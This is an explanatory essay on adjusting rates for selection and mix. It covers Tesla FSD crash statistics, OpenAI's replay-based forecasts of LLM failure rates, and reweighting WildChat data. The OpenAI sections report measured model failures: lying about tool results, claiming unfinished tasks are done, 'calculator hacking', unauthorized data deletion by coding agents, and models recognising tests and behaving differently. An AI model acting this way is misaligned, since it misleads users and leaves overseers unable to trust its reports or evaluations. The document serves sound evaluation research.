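FSD's overall crash rate will also change as people use it on different roads. Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36 per cent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 per cent in its October 2026 report. At the rates in the table, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7 per cent. Motorhead interprets the recent rise in crashes as a decline in safety, which may be right, but the rates must first be adjusted for the change in roads.

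### Which cars make a fair comparison

Much of the dispute over Tesla's figures concerns the comparison with the average American car. To get a US average for major collisions, Tesla divided the miles driven by all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla chose these data as the closest in severity to its own major collisions, but many cars need towing after crashes in which no airbag inflates.

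Reuters measured the effect of this mismatch in a May 2026 investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026). Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the US road safety regulator, recalculated Tesla's earlier claim that cars using FSD or Autopilot travel ten times as far between crashes. When he used airbag crashes for both sides of the comparison, the figure fell to about three times. If the same correction applies to Tesla's newer claim of seven times, that figure falls to about two.

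The age of the cars also distorts the comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many US vehicles lack automatic emergency braking. Even among Teslas, early cars without active safety features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles in 2025, 2.3 times the rate of manually driven cars with those features on a similar mix of roads. The two groups' drivers may also differ, so newer technology might not explain the whole gap.

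The national data also have no breakdown by road type that matches Tesla's, so Tesla assumed that the ratio of highway to non-highway crash rates is the same nationally as in its own manually driven fleet. This makes the US figures for each road type too high if Americans drive a smaller share of their miles on highways than Tesla owners do. If 28 per cent of national miles were on highways, as in SHRP 2, the highway and non-highway figures would both be about 19 per cent too high.

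Koopman objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the November 2025 report didn't define "highway" clearly. An interstate is far safer than a rural state highway with junctions, so a category that mixed the two would make comparisons unfair. The 2026 dashboard partly fixes this by limiting highways to controlled-access roads, although outsiders still can't check how Tesla classified each road.

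Tesla's best defence is that its case doesn't depend on the US average. It calls the comparison between FSD and manual driving in its own cars the "most direct and statistically valid" one, because the same sensors and definitions apply to both. I think this is right, and most objections to the national comparison are much weaker here. For example, Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was so severe. Missing crashes like these make Tesla look better against the national average, but they affect both sides of a comparison within its fleet.

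Koopman notes that the November 2025 highway figures were 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manual driving with active safety features and 1.5 million for the US average. Cars using FSD went 5.9 times as far per major collision as the average US car, but only 1.8 times as far as similar Teslas driven manually.

The dashboard's FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures appear to cover nearly the whole fleet. Owners who use FSD may also be more careful drivers than those who don't, or live in places with better roads.

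### Taking over before the difficult stretch

Sorting miles by road type accounts for the difference between highways and city streets, but not for differences within each type. A driver on an urban street may use FSD in light traffic and take over for roadworks, heavy rain or a difficult left turn. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Koopman cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare. In each case, the easy miles count as assisted and the difficult ones as manual, even though they are in the same road class.

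An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose urban collectors have 0.3 major collisions per million miles on easy stretches and 2.6 on difficult ones, with or without FSD. If 20 per cent of manual miles are difficult, the manual rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.76. If only 3.6 per cent of FSD miles are difficult, the FSD rate is 0.383. These are the rates in Tesla's table, so a system with no effect would appear to halve the collision rate.

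The selection in this example is strong. Difficult stretches are nearly nine times as dangerous as easy ones, and their share of FSD miles is less than a fifth of their share of manual miles. Weaker selection would explain only part of the reduction. Nobody outside Tesla knows how strong the real selection is, and Tesla acknowledges that the dashboard doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation.

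Finer strata would help only if they captured what the driver was reacting to. Tesla could add weather and time of day, but no map or weather record would show the wobbling cyclist who prompted a driver to take over. The decision to switch the system off is a sign of danger, so some selection is likely to remain in any stratum.

Takeovers also affect which crashes Tesla attributes to FSD. Tesla includes a crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash, which lowers FSD's crash rate and slightly raises the rate it is compared with.

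The shorter window could explain FSD's whole advantage after adjusting for roads only if about 350 crashes recorded as manual were counted as FSD crashes instead, nearly doubling FSD's total of 382. That seems unlikely to me, especially since some crashes within 30 seconds of switching FSD off have nothing to do with it. Tesla has the data and could settle the question by publishing the crash counts for both windows.

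Both rates also come from cars with a human driver. When FSD makes a mistake and the driver corrects it in time, no crash appears in the data. FSD's crash rate therefore reflects the system and an attentive driver together, and doesn't apply to a driverless taxi.

Tesla's tests in Europe avoid some of the selection, because the company fixed the routes through six cities in advance. It reports more than 230,000 tests of situations such as roundabouts and crosswalks, with no safety-critical events. But no one drove the same routes manually for comparison. Its test fleet also drove about 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. This is weak evidence of safety, because at the North American rate for manual driving, the expected number of major collisions of any cause over that distance is only 0.4.

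Reuters found that Tesla had presented its less careful published safety figures, which researchers considered misleading, to authorities in Sweden and the Netherlands (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). In the United States, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated many of the criticisms in a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked the road safety regulator to make companies disclose mileage, road type and operating conditions. Outsiders could then adjust every manufacturer's crash rate for roads, but not for drivers' decisions about when to take over.

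A better design would be for Tesla to offer FSD free to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then compare the two halves' crashes over all their miles, including those driven manually. Each crash would count toward the driver's group whether or not FSD was on, so taking over before a difficult junction wouldn't change which group a later crash belonged to. The measured effect would be smaller, because the group offered FSD would still drive many miles manually, but it couldn't be caused by where drivers chose to use FSD or when they took over.

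## Replaying real ChatGPT conversations to forecast failure rates

A chatbot developer can take conversations that people had with an older model and have a new model answer the same messages, whereas Tesla can't send a car back to the junctions where its drivers took over. Users then have no influence over which model gets the difficult questions, and the developer can estimate the new model's failure rate before the public uses it.

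Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would fail in each of 20 ways, then checked the forecasts against real ChatGPT conversations after its release. When a failure rate changed a lot, the method was good at predicting whether it would rise or fall. But on average, its forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it.

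### How a replay works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. It has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance of selection.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of failures to count.
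5. Have another model grade each reply for every failure on the list, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
6. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

This uniform random sample needs no weights because it already has roughly the right mix of messages. If 1 per cent of all messages concern self-harm, about 1 per cent of the sample will too, so the overall failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of replies. Mild and acute cases within each category also appear in roughly the right proportion, even if nobody has thought to separate them.

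Replaying the same messages to two models also gives a directly standardized comparison, since both models receive the same mix of messages. The rates are per 100,000 replies, so they are not comparable to rates per conversation or per user.

If a model behaves differently because it recognizes an ordinary test, its measured failure rate could be wrong in every stratum, and reweighting can't correct that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100 per cent of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones.

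### Whose conversations the sample covers

The sample has the right mix only for the traffic it came from, and Williams and colleagues left out a good deal of ChatGPT's and OpenAI's other traffic:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history
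- conversations with file attachments
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees

They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The target population is therefore a Thinking model's replies to users who share their data, in ordinary saved ChatGPT conversations without attachments.

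A company that wants to build a counselling service through the API is outside that population. Weighting can't correct for the missing traffic because the sample contains none of it, the same lack of support as in a hospital that admits no children. The omission could raise or lower the overall rate. People may well choose a temporary chat for subjects they don't want on record, while business customers may ask fewer sensitive questions than the public.

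Traffic excluded from the sample could make the overall failure rate higher or lower than the sampled rate. Suppose the sampled traffic makes up 60 per cent of all replies and has 10 failures per 100,000. If the other 40 per cent has 40 failures per 100,000, the overall rate is 22 per 100,000, but if it has 2, the overall rate is 6.8. Williams and colleagues don't report how much traffic their exclusions removed.

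The forecasts also leave out ChatGPT's safeguards outside the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore expects users to encounter fewer forbidden replies than forecast.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Eleven of the 20 failure categories concern harmful content, such as harassment, sexual content or support for a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from conversations with GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues also worked out what the method would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

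The team registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4's release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real failure rates. Outsiders have to trust that the team hadn't seen the results, because OpenAI already held the conversations from 12 to 26 March that it later used to check the forecasts.

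Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes no change, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is GPT-5.2's real rate. The other uses what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, which are real conversations chosen because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI already used these prompts in release decisions, but only for nine of the harmful-content categories.

### Predicting the direction of change

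The simulation and the difficult prompts each gave predictions for 27 changes, across nine categories and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The table shows how often each method predicted the correct direction.

| | Real rate changed at least 1.5 times | Real rate changed less | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 14 | 20 of 27 |
| Difficult prompts | 7 of 13 (54%) | 9 of 14 | 16 of 27 |

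The simulation was clearly better for large changes. For small changes, neither method did much better than chance. This matters less because small changes are less likely to affect whether a model is released.

Part of the simulation's lead comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts could only predict no change, which counted as a miss all three times. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 on large changes and the difficult prompts score 7 of 10. This is a real weakness of fixed tests, but it arises because the prompts have become too easy and is little evidence about whether their mix is wrong.

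Developers also don't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, but they do know how large a change the simulation predicts. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. That is still a good record, and it is closer to the number a developer could use.

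### Predicting the rate itself

Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are over 100 times as common as others, and any method that identifies the common ones will have one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

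OpenAI reports that the simulation's median error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change also had a median error of about 1.5.

The methods differ more in individual categories. The table gives eight of the 20, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
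|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate tripled, almost exactly as forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that this failure would almost disappear, but its rate also tripled. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been only about 3 times too low.

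Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the search for new kinds of failure works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it in a simulation before that model's release. One fairly common failure is a weak test, though, and GPT-5.4 had no new failures for the search to find.

To test whether the simulation beat the no-change assumption overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If a forecast rate is p and graders find K failures in N real replies, its loss is

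L(p) = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To see how easily chance could produce such a result, the researchers reversed the sign of the difference in each category in every possible combination. About two thirds of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it was better.

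This result depends heavily on a few common failures, because they count for much more in the loss than rare ones. The simulation's total loss across all categories was 0.00065 higher than the no-change assumption's. Fabricated facts alone added 0.00100 to that difference, so the simulation would have had the lower loss without them. But lying about tools reduced the difference by 0.00097, and excluding either category would be arbitrary.

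The same category shows why publishing corrections helps. A copying error in the registered figures put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. Some of this pattern is inevitable, since a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times wherever the rate changed that much. Still, the results suggest that a developer could sensibly use the old rates as a starting point and the simulation as a warning of large changes.

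The simulation forecast failure rates somewhat better than the difficult prompts did, with a lower loss in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But a score on those prompts is hard to convert into a real-world rate. Williams and colleagues did it by fitting a separate line for each category to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The researchers also had to correct an error in the comparison of the two methods after seeing the results, so they don't count it as a confirmed finding.

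### Was the mix wrong, or the replay?

A forecast like this can be wrong in two ways. People may ask GPT-5.4 for different things from what they asked GPT-5.2, which would make the shares w_k wrong. GPT-5.4 may also respond differently in a replay than in ChatGPT, even to the same message, which would make the failure rates r_k wrong.

To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This gives three rates for each failure: the original forecast F, the rate S from GPT-5.4's replay of its own conversations, and the real rate P. They are related by

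P / F = (S / F) × (P / S)

S / F measures the error from the changed mix, because the model and the replay software are the same and only the conversations differ. P / S measures the error from the replay environment, which is everything around the model, such as the software that runs it and the tools it can use. The two errors can offset each other. For example, if F is 10, S is 20 and P is 12, the mix error is a factor of 2 and the environment error is a factor of 0.6, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.2.

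The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that they generated the replays with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They have since fixed this mismatch. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search in a replay may return different pages from the original search, or fail when the original succeeded. This may be why calculator hacking, in which the model misuses a browser, had the largest error.

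The small mix error is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply old usage data to a new model. But the 2.5-times limit comes from comparing two replays, and a failure that rarely occurs in the replay environment will look equally rare in both, however much the mix has changed. The releases were also only months apart and served similar uses. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

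The mix here also includes the earlier replies in each conversation, not only the users' requests. When GPT-5.4 answers the fifth message in a conversation, the four earlier replies come from GPT-5.2, which may have handled the conversation differently than GPT-5.4 would have. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to it. Early experiments with several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

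Williams and colleagues spread their sample over a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the latest traffic might have been a better choice. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began. Failure rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they changed between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during that time.

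None of this checks the grader, because the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the replays and the real replies. If it makes the same mistakes in both, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are wrong. Grading errors especially distort the rates of rare failures. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000 would add 2 failures per 100,000, more than half the measured self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000. For dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model that reasoned less openly would appear more honest.

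### Later forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has included replay forecasts in several system cards since March 2026. The harassment forecasts show why readers shouldn't compare rates across cards. The forecast rate was 47 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 in March, 56 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

The fall to 8.6 probably comes mostly from changes in the method or the conversations rather than in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and finds no statistically significant change in harassment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had already called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases".

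By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates after release. This is a serious gap, because that comparison would show whether the forecasts can be trusted. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons for future system cards.

The July card improves the method by comparing two simulations instead of comparing a simulation with real traffic. If the replay environment halves the rate of some failure for both models, their ratio will still be right. In the earlier harassment data, for example, replays gave a rate of 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3 per cent. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

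The gain is smaller across all nine categories that have the necessary figures. For GPT-5.4, the geometric mean error is a factor of 1.39 when the old real rate is multiplied by the ratio of the two simulated rates, compared with 1.48 for the original forecasts and 1.64 for assuming no change. The correction works only if the environment distorts both models' rates equally, which may not be true if the new model uses tools differently.

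The comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40 per cent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 per cent fewer harmful replies on mental health. OpenAI used a 10 per cent significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance. It also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations to measure the environment error. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar failures.

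OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, using tasks from its own staff. A replay with real tools could delete real files, so another model imitates the tools' responses, and it can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. Williams and colleagues had a judge model compare each replay with the original and pick the real one. The judge mistook the replay for the original 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of this information and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. The judge made this mistake less often for later models, at 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

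The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unauthorized actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size. This check is useful but less precise than the one for GPT-5.4, because the card doesn't show the two increases side by side.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of these coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 severe flags and Astra had 34, a reduction of 53 per cent. With so few flags, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 30 to 70 per cent.

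Astra was also more likely to suspect a test. Its written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6 per cent of replays, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags. Astra's stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain its better result, although unstated suspicion might.

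## Weighting a public chat dataset to match current use

Regulators, academics and rival companies can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic as OpenAI does. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has tested how well replays of these old conversations predict the failures of its recent models. The replays were informative, but clearly less accurate than replays of recent traffic. OpenAI did not weight the conversations, so an outsider might be able to do better by reweighting them to match current use.

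### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, then graded the replies for the same failures as in their private replays. The failure rates they forecast from these replies missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given failure 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

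In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to two older models, o3 and GPT-5. About 95 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate. This is encouraging because it means conversations from 2023 can trigger a failure that no model had at the time.

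The blog post and the paper give different errors for dishonesty and similar failures:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error when the grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Mean error when it doesn't | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the difference to the additional models. If both columns are simple averages over the same failures, o3 and GPT-5 must have had a mean error of about 5.3. These were the two oldest models, whose users were closest in time to WildChat's, so the age of the conversations is probably not the only problem. The two lists of failures also differ slightly. For example, the blog post includes biological risk and leaves out sexual content involving minors.

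The second row of errors matters to outsiders, who usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error rose modestly, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat did worst on six failures that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agent-like work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. They report that the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure can't be on the same scale as the table, because an error factor is never below 1. The six would have to average at least 37, and the mean for all eight dishonesty-type failures, which include these six, would be at least 28 instead of 3.6. A few extreme misses may dominate the 37-fold figure. A separate measure based on the forecasts' loss also showed significantly worse results for the six, so the finding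 that WildChat did worse on them is more reliable than the reported size of the difference.

### What weights could repair

Weights change only the mix of conversations, so they can't correct errors from the replay environment. An outsider could realistically aim to reduce the error from 2.44 toward 1.75.

Part of the remaining gap is due to chance. GPT-5.4's real rate of self-harm failures was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, so 100,000 replays would contain about four, and could easily contain two or six. Weighting can't remove this sampling error and usually increases it.

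An outsider could correct one difference between the WildChat sample and the private replays using WildChat alone, by drawing user messages at random instead of conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages for the private replays, so a conversation with 20 messages had 20 chances of selection. They sampled WildChat by conversation, which gave long and short conversations the same chance. About 67 per cent of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages. If those conversations averaged 1.5 messages and the rest averaged 6 (invented figures), the longer ones would make up a third of the sample but contain two thirds of its messages.

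WildChat's users are also unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the service needed no account and had looser usage limits than ordinary ChatGPT. It may therefore have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted prohibited content. Nobody knows the users' ages or occupations, so the data can be weighted only by what they wrote and where they were. The earlier comparison of Claude 3 Opus with Llama used WildChat's category shares as its target, so its results reflect this unusual group of users.

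A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later months from prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. These prompts appear to come from scripts, so the study used only conversations from before September 2024.

Some conversations are missing from the public data entirely. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. Researchers sometimes remove more. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from the original WildChat after excluding those tagged as adversarial or explicit. This exclusion is reasonable for studying ordinary use, but weighting the remaining conversations cannot produce a failure rate for all users.

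### Poststratification and raking

If an outsider knows what share of current use falls in each stratum, the simplest correction is poststratification. Every observation in stratum k gets the weight

weight = (share of stratum k in the target population) / (share of stratum k in the sample)

Weighting a public chat dataset to match current use applies the arithmetic of direct standardization to one system. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. The study sorts pages into cells, estimates the AI-generated share in each, then averages the shares, weighting each by the number of pages in its cell. It has exact page counts for some kinds of page and estimates the rest from a separate sample.

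Poststratification requires the full cross-table, which gives the share of use for every combination of characteristics. A company might publish only that 40 per cent of use is technical and 50 per cent involves long conversations, without saying how much is both. Raking is a method for weighting data when only these separate totals are available. The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan described it in 1940, when the US census asked some questions of everyone and others of only a sample. They wanted tables from the sample to agree with the totals from the full count.

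Raking adjusts the sample to one published total at a time. The first adjustment makes the technical share right, the second makes the long share right but may disturb the first, and the analyst repeats the cycle until both hold. An invented sample of chatbot conversations shows the steps:

| | Failures per 100,000 | Sample | After matching topic | After matching length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 5 | 60% | 45% | 30% |
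| Long chat | 10 | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Short technical | 20 | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| Long technical | 200 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Overall rate | | 18 | 29.75 | 48.5 |

Technical conversations make up 20 per cent of the sample and should make up 40, so the first step doubles their weight and multiplies that of the others by 0.75. Long conversations then make up 25 per cent and should make up 50, so the second step doubles their weight and multiplies that of short ones by two thirds. The technical share is still 40 per cent, so raking stops after one cycle, though real data usually need several. The reweighting raises the estimated failure rate from 18 to 48.5 per 100,000.

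### When the published totals are not enough

Suppose that long technical work is really 35 per cent of current use, with 5 per cent short technical, 45 per cent short chat and 15 per cent long chat. These shares also add up to 40 per cent technical and 50 per cent long, so they agree with everything the company published. But the true failure rate is

0.45 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.35 × 200 = 74.75

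Raking has corrected barely more than half of the error, and nothing in its output would warn the analyst.

The estimate is too low because raking takes the relationship between topic and length from the sample. In the sample, a quarter of technical conversations are long, the same share as for chat, so topic and length are unrelated, and raking keeps them unrelated. But in current use, seven eighths of technical conversations are long. A change like this could plausibly have happened since 2023, as people moved from asking for a few lines of code to giving a model a whole project.

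If x is the share of long technical work, the two totals determine the other three shares, and the overall rate is

R = 13.5 + 175x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 0.40, the published totals are compatible with any rate from 13.5 to 83.5. Reporting this range would be less precise than reporting 48.5, but more honest about what the totals establish.

The 175 (200 − 20 − 10 + 5) is the number of failures per 100,000 long technical conversations beyond what the separate effects of length and topic would predict. If these conversations had 25 failures per 100,000 instead of 200, the two effects would just add together. The overall rate would be 13.5 whatever the cross-table, and raking would be exact. Raking is therefore riskiest for failures that depend on a combination of circumstances, which probably include many agent-like failures.

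If the company published one more figure, that 87.5 per cent of technical conversations are long, the outsider could fill in all four cells and use poststratification.

### Calibration

Calibration generalizes both methods. Jean-Claude Deville and Carl-Erik Särndal set it out in 1992. The analyst gives each observation i a starting weight d_i, then looks for new weights w_i that are as close as possible to the old ones while satisfying

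Σ w_i x_i = T

Here x_i is a list of facts about observation i, and T is the list of known totals. The facts can be yes-or-no categories, as in raking, or quantities. For example, if a company published the average number of messages in a conversation, an analyst could match that average without dividing conversations into short and long.

"As close as possible" can mean several things. In raking, closeness depends on the ratio of new weight to old, so the adjustments multiply. In the example, being long triples a conversation's weight and being technical multiplies it by 2.67, so a long technical conversation goes from the short-chat weight of 0.5 to 4. Another common method minimizes the squared changes, Σ (w_i − d_i)² / d_i, and its adjustments add. With the same sample and totals, it gives long technical conversations a weight of 3 and a share of 15 per cent, so the estimated failure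 rate is 39.75 instead of 48.5.

Deville and Särndal showed that the choice between these versions makes little difference in a large random sample, because the starting weights are already nearly right and calibration only corrects for chance. WildChat is not a random sample of anyone's current users, so the corrections are large and the choice can matter. An outsider could calculate the estimate both ways as a quick check. A large disagreement would suggest that the published totals don't determine the estimate, though agreement wouldn't prove that they do.

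### The usage shares companies publish

OpenAI publishes the most useful totals for ChatGPT. Its 2025 study of consumer use, summarized in *How people are using ChatGPT*, found that three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Gizmodo reported from the same study that only 4.2 per cent of messages were about computer programming. The work-related share fell from about 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent a year later.

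OpenAI now updates such figures regularly in a dataset called Signals. OpenAI's guide to the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. A language model sorted each message by topic, by whether it was for work, and by whether the user was asking for something, wanted a task done or was expressing a feeling. The guide includes the model's instructions, so outsiders can sort WildChat in much the same way.

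Signals provides part of the cross-table. It gives the share of messages that are work-related, and the share of each topic within work and non-work messages. Multiplying these gives the share of messages in each combination of topic and work status, so an outsider can poststratify by both together. The same is possible for work and intent. Raking is needed only to combine the work-by-topic and work-by-intent tables. OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy, so the figures are slightly inexact.

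Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, give an idea of how large the corrections might be. They classified 37,845 conversations from Australian users in WildChat-4.8M and compared them with the worldwide figures from Signals:

| | WildChat, Australia | Signals, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
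| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |
| Self-expression, as a share of non-work use | 40.7% | 11.0% |

Weighting this sample to match the work share alone would make its topics less representative. Work conversations would get a weight of 0.61 and all others 1.61. Self-expression is almost entirely non-work, so its share would rise from 16.7 to about 26 per cent, further from the 7.5 per cent in Signals. If self-expression had unusually many failures, the weighted failure rate could be a worse estimate than the unweighted one.

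Weighting by the cross-table of topic and work avoids this, but it makes some weights large. Each non-work conversation about practical guidance would count 6.5 times, while each one about self-expression would count 0.43 times. The estimate would then depend heavily on relatively few conversations, which lowers its effective sample size.

Not all of the gaps in the table are real differences in use. Some may reflect how Australians differ from the rest of the world, but Ma and colleagues classified conversations from the United States and Britain in the same way, and these also had larger work shares than Signals, at 51.0 and 40.9 per cent. Ma and colleagues describe academic activity as work, whereas OpenAI's instructions refer to "work/employment", so the two may count a student's essay differently. Ma and colleagues also didn't check the classifier's labels by hand. Their data include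 the months with scripted prompts, which may help explain why translation was the most common category. Weighting to Signals with mismatched labels would treat differences in labelling as differences in use.

Even perfectly matched labels would leave out much of what affects risk. The published tables in the first version have no breakdown by conversation length or tool use, the two factors most likely to affect agent-like failures. The self-expression topic combines greetings, role play and conversations about relationships and feelings, so a greeting gets the same weight as a message from a person in distress. Such coarse strata are a bigger problem for old data, because the typical request within a topic may have changed since 2023.

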